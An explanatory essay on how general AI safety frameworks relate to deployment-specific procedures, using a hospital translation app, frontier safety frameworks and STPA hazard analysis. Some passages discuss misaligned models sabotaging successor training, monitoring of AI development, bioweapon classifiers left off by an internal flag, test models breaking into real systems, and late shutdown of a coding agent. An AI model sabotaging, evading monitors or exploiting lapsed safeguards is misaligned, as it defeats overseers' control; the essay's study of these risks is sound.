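# Deployment-specific safety procedures within general AI safety frameworks

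## General safety policies and procedures for one setting

Companies that build AI systems publish safety policies meant to apply wherever people use those systems. Such a policy might rule out help with making weapons, or commit the company to certain tests before it releases a model. It applies equally to a school, a bank and a hospital, so it contains very little about any of them. Some hazards exist in only one setting because they depend on a particular road layout, database or group of patients. Controlling them requires a deployment-specific procedure, which is a written rule or sequence of steps for using a system safely in one named setting. It is not obvious who should write this procedure, because the people who understand the model and the people who understand the setting usually work for different organisations.

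### Developer, deployer and front-line operator

The developer builds the AI model or system. The deployer, which might be a hospital, a taxi company or a software firm, puts it to use in a particular setting. The front-line operator is the person who uses or supervises the system at the moment it acts, such as a clinician or an engineer. The EU AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, calls the developer a "provider", which supplies a system under its own name, and defines a "deployer" as whoever uses a system under its own authority for more than private purposes. The Act also defines a "downstream provider", which builds a model into its own system, so more than two organisations can be involved. For example, a hospital may well buy a translation app from a firm that got the model from another company.

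A developer knows how it trained its model and how the model performed in tests, and it can retrain the model or add safeguards. But it often cannot see where the model is used. Google's *TranslateGemma model card* describes a family of open translation models for 55 languages, which anyone who accepts the licence can get immediately. A developer in that position can warn only in general terms. NVIDIA, for example, warns in its model card for *Riva-Translate-4B-Instruct-v2* that accuracy varies with the domain, use, noise and context. The warning is correct, but a hospital manager could not tell from it whether a Burmese-speaking patient will understand her prescription.

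The deployer knows the building, the patients and the other software in use. *Recital 93* in the preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explains that deployers of high-risk systems can identify risks that nobody foresaw during development, because they know the context and the people affected. A deployer usually cannot repair the model, but it chooses the tasks, the staff and the checks, and it can decline to use the system at all. A deployer that knows the setting may still not monitor how the system is used there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that businesses building on Claude often do not follow the conversations in real time, although they take on responsibility for appropriate use when they accept its usage policies.

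The front-line operator can notice a puzzled face or an odd command on the screen, and can stop, ask again or call a colleague. But operators can seldom change the model or the procedure, and they may not be able to help even when they are present. At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University described a case in which people overseeing self-driving cars could not intervene in time to prevent a crash. David Bates of Harvard worried that people would oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improved. This is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

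No party sees the whole hazard, so each has to share what it knows with the others. Under guidance from the NHS, England's public health service, a hospital may ask the manufacturer of a health IT system for its safety case report, which covers the risks the manufacturer found and any "transferred" controls, meaning safeguards the manufacturer leaves the hospital to carry out. Information also has to go back to the manufacturer, through what the AI Act calls "post-market monitoring", in which providers collect and review experience from the use of their systems.

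The word "operator" is ambiguous here. Anthropic uses it for deployers, the companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products. According to the European Commission text, the AI Act uses it for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors. Safety engineers often mean the person at the controls. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, lists "human operators" among the parts of an AI system, next to models, software and hardware, but also uses "operators" for the organisations that run safety-critical systems. The meaning of "developer" varies too. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. In that summary, OpenAI sets the limits,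 "developers", who are deployers of OpenAI's model, direct their applications within them, and users steer within the bounds set by both.

### One translation model in two settings

A hazard is a system state that, combined with particular conditions around the system, can lead to harm. A change in those conditions can therefore create or remove a hazard even if the system stays the same.

A translation model that occasionally reverses the meaning of a sentence can do more harm in one setting than in another. In a travel app, a tourist who gets the wrong platform for her train may notice the error on the departure board, ask again and lose a few minutes. In a hospital, a doctor might use the same model to ask a patient who speaks little English to consent to cancer treatment. The patient may agree to something she has misunderstood, and the error is hard to catch because she cannot compare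 the translation with the original and the doctor cannot read the translation.

Errors of this kind occur with real clinical speech. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared how the app and trained interpreters translated 14 passages of doctors' speech, taken from recorded outpatient visits, into six languages. An investigator read the passages into the app. Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated the results back into English, and a clinician who did not know which versions came from the app judged which errors were clinically significant. The app made such errors in 28 of 84 translations (33.3%), and the interpreters made them in 4 of 84 (4.8%). In one passage, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "if you don't have a headache every morning", which could confuse a patient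 about when to take a medicine.

The study is small, covers one app, and reuses the same 14 passages in every language, so its exact rates deserve little weight. A larger comparison, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, found a similar pattern for written text, with an important exception. Professional translators scored 148 sections of hospital discharge instructions in each of four languages. In Spanish, both AI and professional translations had errors with clinical impact in 7% of sections. In Somali, AI translations had such errors in 92% of sections and professional translations in 13%. The setting can therefore differ between patients in the same ward, because machine translation that serves a Spanish speaker about as well as a professional would may be dangerous for a Somali speaker.

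*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in London, suggests that a better translator may not solve the hospital's problem. Bengali- and Sylheti-speaking volunteers received either a machine or a professional translation of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. The machine translation had 11 errors serious enough to change the meaning, compared with 1 in the professional version. One error turned a line about the medicine killing as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction for the patient to kill them. Yet both groups understood about equally little. Only 10 of 61 readers of the machine translation and 9 of 60 readers of the professional one understood that the treatment aims at a longer and better life and will not cure the disease.

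The volunteers then went through a simulated consent interview with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Among those who also had a consent form in Bengali and English side by side, 27 of 45 understood the aim of treatment, compared with 16 of 46 who had the usual English form. These were healthy people imagining the illness of a friend or relative, and real patients may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that the hazard does not lie wholly in the model, because the bilingual form improved comprehension, while better translation of the booklet removed most of the serious errors without improving it.

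Banning machine translation from the hospital would also carry a risk. *Beyond translation*, a review, notes that human interpreters are often scarce, late or expensive. It also cites work in which more than 90% of sentences in machine-translated Spanish and Chinese discharge instructions had no errors that could affect a patient's understanding. If the ban leaves a patient with a relative as interpreter, she may be worse off. Feinberg and colleagues cite evidence that untrained interpreters make clinically consequential errors more often than professionals do.

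### How safety engineers record a hazard

A hazard log is a maintained record of each known hazard, with its causes, risk rating, controls and the person responsible for it. The rating combines the likelihood and severity of the harm. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, suppliers must provide a log that records each hazard's detection, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, with dated or numbered versions. An entry in the hospital's log might be "patient receives a reversed medication instruction", with the languages affected, the checks in place and the name of the clinician responsible for them.

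A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain adopted the method for nuclear regulation in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after accidents of their own. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is no robust evidence that they work and that they can become a paperwork exercise. They also note that recent safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models mostly leave out the setting. These assess whether a model has capabilities that threaten society, such as helping an attacker make a biological weapon, so a translation model could easily pass and still mislead the patient in the consent interview.

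The operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, time, users, connected systems) under which a system's designers intend it to work safely. To illustrate what can happen at the edge of this domain, Cummings told the National Academies workshop that the robotaxi company Cruise had expanded in San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses, which have a joint in the middle. She concluded that nobody should assume a system developed for one context will work in another. A hospital can define such a domain for AI translation. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* reports a recommendation that organisations begin with the document types and language pairs that AI handles consistently well. A hospital might therefore include routine discharge summaries in Spanish but exclude surgery consent forms in Korean. System-level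 hazard analysis, a family of methods for working out in advance how harm could arise, starts from a description of these conditions.

### From policy to instruction

Safety rules come at different levels of detail. A policy states what an organisation commits to and who is responsible for it. A framework provides the categories and methods for carrying out a policy across many uses, as in the frontier safety frameworks that AI developers publish for severe risks from their most capable models. A procedure sets out the steps for one setting and who takes them. An instruction tells one person what to do at one point. The distinction between policy and framework is loose, and "general framework" can cover any safety policy written for all or many uses of a system.

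In the hospital, the policy might be that every patient receives information about treatment in a language she understands. The framework might grade documents and languages by the harm a mistranslation could do, and require a human translator above a certain grade. Under the procedure for cancer treatment consent in Bengali, the clinic might book an interpreter, give the patient the bilingual form, and ask her to explain the treatment in her own words before anyone signs. An example of an instruction is "Ask her now whether she expects to be cured."

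The policy could stand for years, but the detailed procedure goes out of date when the clinic changes its form, when patients arrive who speak another language, or when the developer updates the model. Every added step also leaves less room for individual judgment, and a step that suits most patients will sometimes be wrong for a particular one.

### Three questions to ask of any case

Who could have foreseen the hazard? Who wrote the procedure and kept it up to date? And who held discretion when it mattered?

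In the consent interview, the developer could foresee that its model would sometimes mistranslate medical talk, but only the hospital could foresee that this clinic would rely on it for consent with these patients. The doctor might notice a mistranslation if the patient's answer made no sense, but not if the patient only nodded.

A setting may well have no written procedure. Hibbs and colleagues found guidelines for translating consent forms in clinical trials but none for routine cancer care. Feinberg and colleagues cite data suggesting that many healthcare organisations adopted commercial translation platforms without systematically checking whether the platforms suited clinical work.

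The doctor would then have to decide whether to postpone the interview or use her phone. Some systems give the model discretion too. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement in Claude to giving it strict rules, but it sees a case for firm rules where errors would be very serious or where individual judgement may not be reliable enough. The same test is reasonable for people. A doctor who knows no Bengali can't judge a Bengali translation well, and a mistake about cancer treatment could do serious harm, so the hospital has good reason to decide in advance that this interview needs an interpreter. But the doctor can see for herself whether the patient is too tired or frightened to go on today, and her judgement would probably work better there than a fixed rule.

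## What developers' frontier safety frameworks look for and leave out

A hospital's translation app may run on a model from a company with a frontier safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks.

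In a frontier safety framework, a developer explains how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. How much a hospital manager can infer about her own wards from a model having passed depends on what the developer was looking for. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's took effect in July. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

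### From a named risk to a release decision

The three companies follow roughly the same steps. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows them most clearly. The company first names the domains in which a model could contribute to severe harm, such as cyberattacks. For each domain, it identifies the main ways a model could cause the harm, and then the minimum capabilities the model would need, which it calls a "critical capability level". Version 3.1 added lower "tracked capability levels" in some domains, for harms that are significant but not severe.

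The company then runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to a critical level. The testers give the model extra software and computing power where appropriate, because the people who later build on it will do the same. They also set an alert threshold that the model is meant to reach before the critical level. When the model reaches this threshold, staff examine it more closely and prepare a response. This usually includes security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment measures such as further safety training and monitoring.

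Finally, for a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind uses a safety case to judge the risk that remains after these measures, and goes ahead if it finds that risk acceptable. The company may count in the model's favour that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since one more such model would add little risk. If a model reaches none of the critical levels, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development or deployment without this judgement.

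Testers can't always tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. "Critical" is the higher of the two capability levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert opinion.

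Anthropic used to specify in advance which safeguards each level of capability would require. It found such lists too rigid, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on written arguments about risk. One threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. Past that threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain automatic filters (classifiers) on what users ask and what the model answers, to control who may work without these filters, and to regularly try to break them.

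Crossing a different threshold may oblige Anthropic to do much less. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that at the threshold for sabotage by AI systems, the company commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. Anthropic also publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report with its overall assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether planned releases can go ahead.

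Even a numerical threshold can leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

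Outside experts with good access may still disagree with a developer about whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

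### Which risks are on the lists

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second document, written mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, on its Transparency Hub. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a "misaligned" system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

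| Document | Risks it covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |
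| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

Which risks a framework lists depends on definitions and laws as well as on what models can do. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because the category did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced, and argued that OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying that persuasion also needs a response from society. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation among the risks in its document for regulators.

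OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if it meets five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The mistranslated consent interview passes some of these tests. It is plausible, Feinberg and colleagues have measured errors of this kind, and the harm to a patient who agrees to the wrong treatment may well be irreversible. But it fails on severity because it injures one patient at a time, so OpenAI's staff would set this hazard aside even if they applied their framework perfectly.

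The developers are open about these limits. Anthropic restricts its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects. Google DeepMind likewise refers to Google's wider safety practices. These other policies and practices cover many more kinds of harm, but they are also general. A usage policy mainly limits what customers may do with a model, so it does little to help a doctor who has a proper purpose but cannot tell that the translation is wrong.

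### Settings, internal use and the time after release

The frameworks do cover the deployment setting, mostly in terms of who gets access. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It also considers the scope of the deployment when judging the remaining risk of misuse. According to its policy updates page, Anthropic planned in October 2024 to fit safeguards to the deployment context and expected users by vetting partners who needed looser filters. Security professionals can now apply to its Cyber Verification Program to do work that its safeguards would otherwise restrict.

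This vetting establishes whether a customer is trustworthy. A cancer clinic would presumably pass, but it would not learn from the vetting whether the model can handle a consent interview in Somali.

Anthropic defines one of its thresholds, which concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, partly by how a system is used. People must rely on the system heavily, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold in one organisation but not in another. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors, and later perhaps in governments. The threshold covers only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, so it would ordinarily exclude an AI agent wiping a company's customer records.

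The companies have different rules for models that only their own staff use. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed in public. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse to pass its risk test only before external deployment, but for machine learning research, where the danger may well arise inside the company, it also requires the test before "high-risk internal deployment".

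Critics find these provisions weak. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the second version's attention to misalignment during internal use but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reprints Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's promises about internal models appear only in the document it describes as voluntary.

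The frameworks from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI call for another look at risk after release when the developer makes certain changes. Google DeepMind repeats its assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis, in addition to its regular reports, when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI also reassesses a model after a significant change in how it offers the model, such as letting customers train it further. But a customer can create a new hazard by using an unchanged model for a different purpose. If a hospital that has used a model to translate car-park signs starts using it for consent interviews, nothing in these rules would prompt the developer to reassess it.

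Developers monitor use after release, and much of what they look for is deliberate abuse. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted over about eight months in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Google DeepMind tries to learn from incidents in the risk domains it has named. Anthropic also has an address where users can report safety problems, and a doctor could use it to report a mistranslation, but only if she noticed it.

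### How outside assessors rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on what the frameworks miss. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the paper gives a score, quotations from the framework, reasons for the score and a suggested improvement.

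Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The assessors also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. Companies could therefore do much better by copying each other, but they would still fall well short of the standard.

These totals measure a young industry against the practices of much older ones, and the assessors acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They graded only what companies had written, so scores would be too low for a company that does more than it promises and too high for one that breaks its promises. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and Google DeepMind has revised its own, so the ranking may have changed. The gaps that nearly all the companies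 shared are probably better evidence than the ranking.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, a gap directly relevant to hazards that exist in a single setting. Their frameworks start from fixed categories, such as cyberattacks, and define no process for finding threats outside them. Google DeepMind writes in the 2026 version of its framework that it considers a wide range of risks and continues to look for new domains. It names internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and outside research among its sources, but does not mention the organisations that use its models.

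Stelling and colleagues associate the search for unknown risks with open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. This might reveal that a model tends to drop the word "not" when it translates into Somali, but testers at the developer could not discover that one clinic has no interpreter on Thursdays and that its doctors use the app instead.

The assessors also found that the frameworks use vague language where a company has to make a decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*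 similarly criticises the 2026 version for still depending on the company's internal judgement, though it describes that version as an improvement overall.

This matters to a deployer that wants to build on the developer's work. For example, a hospital's hazard log must include a likelihood and a severity for each hazard, such as a mistranslated prescription. A developer's statement that the remaining risk of a biological attack is acceptable does not provide either for that hazard.

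The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also notes that the frameworks are limited in scope. Companies largely decide for themselves which risks to include, and their choices differ.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

These gaps reflect a disagreement about whether anyone can judge a model's safety apart from its use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that nobody can. Their best-known example is the phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. Its text may be identical to that of an honest message from a bank. The harm comes from the link and the sender, and the model that writes the text has no information about either. A model that refused every such request would be useless for ordinary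 business letters. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, for example in email filters.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that some safeguards do belong in the model. His view is compatible with nearly all of the phishing argument, because harm depends on context more for some requests than for others. Detailed instructions for spreading a lethal virus are dangerous in almost any hands, and very few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot for them. A model that refuses to give them is therefore safer in nearly all settings and rarely hinders legitimate work.

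The developers' best argument is that only they can protect every app built on a model at once, and that they don't need to know anything about hospitals or banks to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. A model's ability to help with a weapon is present wherever the model is used. An attacker can choose among thousands of apps built on the same model and will look for the least protected one, so it wouldn't help if most deployers were careful. Few of them could recognise a dangerous question about virology anyway.

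This seems right to me for biological weapons, but a general safeguard works only where someone has turned it on.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

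Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, provided that access controls and monitoring compensated. Both failed on the contractor platforms. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, many without adequate screening, and because logging was off, no reviewer saw the suspicious exchanges. A model that Anthropic later used to search the transcripts flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, leaving 62 others.

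The search therefore found few exchanges that might have been real attempts at misuse. But the gap lasted eleven months, in the domain where the case for a general policy is strongest, and at a company that scored higher than its peers on paper. The developers' argument shows that the same rule can apply everywhere, but somebody still has to check that it is in force on each platform.

Cyberattacks fit the argument less well. A request to find a program's weak points looks much the same whether it comes from an engineer who will repair them or a thief who will exploit them. Anthropic restricts such requests but makes exceptions for professionals it has verified, which in effect accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's point and gives the developer some of the context. Verification shows the developer who is asking, but not what the model is connected to. After the 2026 incidents in which models under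 test broke into real systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had asked outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

With the translation model, each side is right about a different part of the hazard. The developer can train the model to make fewer errors in Somali, which will benefit every hospital that uses the new version, including those unaware of the problem. This supports O'Keefe, although the improvement is unrelated to catastrophic risk and no frontier threshold would call for it. But in the London study by Hibbs and colleagues, the bilingual consent form was what helped, and only the clinic could give it to the patient.

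Anthropic is unusually specific about sabotage by a misaligned model inside an AI company. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, a general framework should handle this risk badly, because it depends heavily on the setting, such as which systems the model can reach, who reviews its code, and whether anyone reads the logs. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also recommends that developers divide up access internally and review code so that no model has much opportunity for sabotage.

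Anthropic can be this specific because it both develops and deploys the model. Its staff know which systems the model can reach, and they can change the permissions themselves. To write anything comparable for the cancer clinic, they would have to find out which languages its patients speak, when an interpreter is available, and what the doctors do when there isn't one.

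## Describing a setting and analysing its hazards

Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards before anyone relies on a system. Two of these methods start from the setting, so an analyst can begin without knowing much about the model. In the first, the analyst describes the conditions in which people will use the system and looks for hazards in them. In the second, the analyst lists the harms people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them.

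### Stating the conditions of use

The concept of an operational design domain comes from automated driving. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a standard definition that includes the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo state such conditions.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, extended the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, and that nobody certifies vehicles in general. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that an assessor must choose one before judging the model's risks. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate assessment for each intended use, with a description under five headings. The right-hand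 column below applies these headings to the hospital's translation app.

| Heading | What the assessor lists | Translation app |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the task | Consent interviews for cancer treatment |
| Users and agents | Everyone who builds, uses or supervises the system or is subject to it, and their roles | Patient, doctor, interpreter |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data, microphone, phone screen |
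| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, age, disability and language | Somali speakers, patients with poor hearing |
| Assets | Data, equipment, money and staff at risk | Recordings of the interview |

The assessor considers what could go wrong when items from different headings combine, working through all the headings. Khlaaf's example is a program that classifies skin lesions. Its training data contain too few images of some groups of patients, and the trigger is its use on a patient who is not white. The program may then miss a cancer. The assessor rates each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). This hazard is rated 2B. The assessor then proposes safeguards, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until no unacceptable risk remains.

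On this scale, a single death is catastrophic, so a hospital could rank a mistranslated consent interview near the top of its list of hazards, even though such an error falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

Khlaaf also separates safety from doing what the designers intended. A self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. Under the matching safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set limit. A car could meet the first requirement on every trip and still cause a crash. Likewise, a model that follows instructions perfectly can be dangerous if the instructions do not suit the setting.

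The frequency rating is the weakest part of the method. Engineers can measure how often a type of pump breaks down, but a machine-learning model's failure rate is harder to estimate because its designers determine how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate these likelihoods. A deployer can test the system on its own cases, as Feinberg and colleagues did with doctors' speech, but for a rare error the rating may be little more than a guess.

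### Tracing harm back to control

Many safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to study how the people, software and machines in a setting affect each other, which a list of conditions does not show by itself. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in a 2018 handbook. Earlier methods, some from the 1940s, mostly traced accidents to broken parts or human errors. Leveson argued in the early 2000s that accidents in complex systems come from inadequate control and can happen even when every part works as designed.

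The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system which losses they want to prevent. A loss can be a death, a breach of privacy or a wasted day. She then identifies the hazards that could lead to each loss and draws a boundary around what the people responsible can control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a roofing company, which can put a fence on the roof it is repairing but not on the house next door.

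Next, she draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller may be a person, an organisation or a program. It sends control actions, such as an order or a dose, to the thing it controls and gets feedback in return. Each controller has a "process model", its representation of the current state of the thing it controls. If the process model is wrong, a decision that is sensible given that model can be dangerous.

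For every control action in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not take the action when safety requires it.
- The controller takes the action when it is dangerous.
- The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops too soon or continues too long.

The analyst writes each unsafe control action as a full sentence that names the controller, the action, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. She then looks for scenarios that could explain the unsafe action, such as when feedback arrives late, the controller's model of the process is wrong, or the command never reaches the machine. She derives a safety requirement from each scenario. *RL-STPA* (2026) treats deriving these requirements as a fifth step, and adapts the method to controllers that learn their decision rules by trial and error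 rather than following rules written by engineers.

### What the method found in machine-learning systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems. The first was a Dutch early warning system that uses linear regression to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The second was a Canadian program under development to set insulin doses for diabetic patients without human involvement. The third consisted of text-to-image models, which artists use to sketch scenes for videos. The researchers drew three boundaries for each system, covering parts of its development as well as its use, and produced nine control diagrams in total.

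Some of the hazards arose from how people used the systems and worked with each other, so testing the model or the dataset would not reveal them. In the sepsis system, a doctor who does not understand why the alarm sounded may order the wrong test, even if the alarm is correct. The diagram also changes with hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the alarm, they control the system, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the system constrains their decisions. For the image models, the analysis showed that the analyst who set the safety requirements was not told what the data scientists had done with them, and might not have time to examine the data before the launch.

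Other findings were more ordinary, such as an insulin pump that fails to release enough insulin. This is a component failure, which a conventional check would probably find. Rismani and colleagues did not run such a check for comparison, so their claim that reviews of single components miss hazards rests on the kinds of hazard they found. The claim is still strong for the sepsis alarm, because the hospital's policy is not part of the model.

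More recently, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, reconstructed from public documents. In the paper's diagram, an oversight team and the company's engineers control the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. One unsafe control action is the oversight team shutting the agent down too late. The team may have noticed the problem in time but needed approval from someone else, or the warning may have waited in a queue. Either delay could happen without a fault in the model or the shutdown command, so a developer could test the model and the command and find nothing wrong.

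Carlucci and colleagues also used the related Functional Resonance Analysis Method to study how safeguards weaken through ordinary use. They found that a company could suddenly create a hazard by replacing the model while its monitoring was still set up for the old one. They had no access to a real company, so they present the hazards they identified as possible and leave the developers to check them.

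### A worked example: a language model and a laboratory robot

Suppose a hospital laboratory tests cancer drugs on cells from patients' tumours. A liquid-handling robot uses disposable plastic tips to transfer tiny volumes of fluid into plates with small wells, and a robotic arm moves the plates. A language model turns the scientist's plan into commands, reads the results and responds to errors. A technician loads the robot in the evening, leaves the system running overnight and comes back if something needs attention.

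The laboratory wants to prevent four losses: an injury, the waste of an irreplaceable tumour sample, damage to the robot, and a false result that someone believes. The first three closely match the dangers that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists for a wrong command in an automated laboratory.

Three hazards could lead to these losses. The arm may move while someone's hands are within its reach. The robot may draw up bubbles with the liquid and transfer the wrong volume. A run may end with part of a patient's sample still in the tips.

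The scientist is at the top of the control structure and approves the plan and its limits. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a real laboratory, where people approved the limits of the experiment before an AI agent could order measurements. In the example, the model sends commands to the robot's control software and receives error messages and sensor readings. The technician can load the plates, pause the run or stop it. But the diagram shows no connection between the technician and the model, so the model cannot detect whether she is standing at the robot. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that traditional laboratory safety rules assume that people are present and can use their judgement and intervene. Here, part of the danger is instead that the model may act as if nobody is there.

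| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The model does not pause when the sensor reports an error | The robot draws up bubbles |
| Taken when dangerous | The model tries again in the same well after a bubble error | The robot draws up bubbles |
| Wrong time or order | The model restarts the arm while the technician is straightening a plate | The arm moves near her hands |
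| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The model ends a transfer halfway | Sample remains in the tips |

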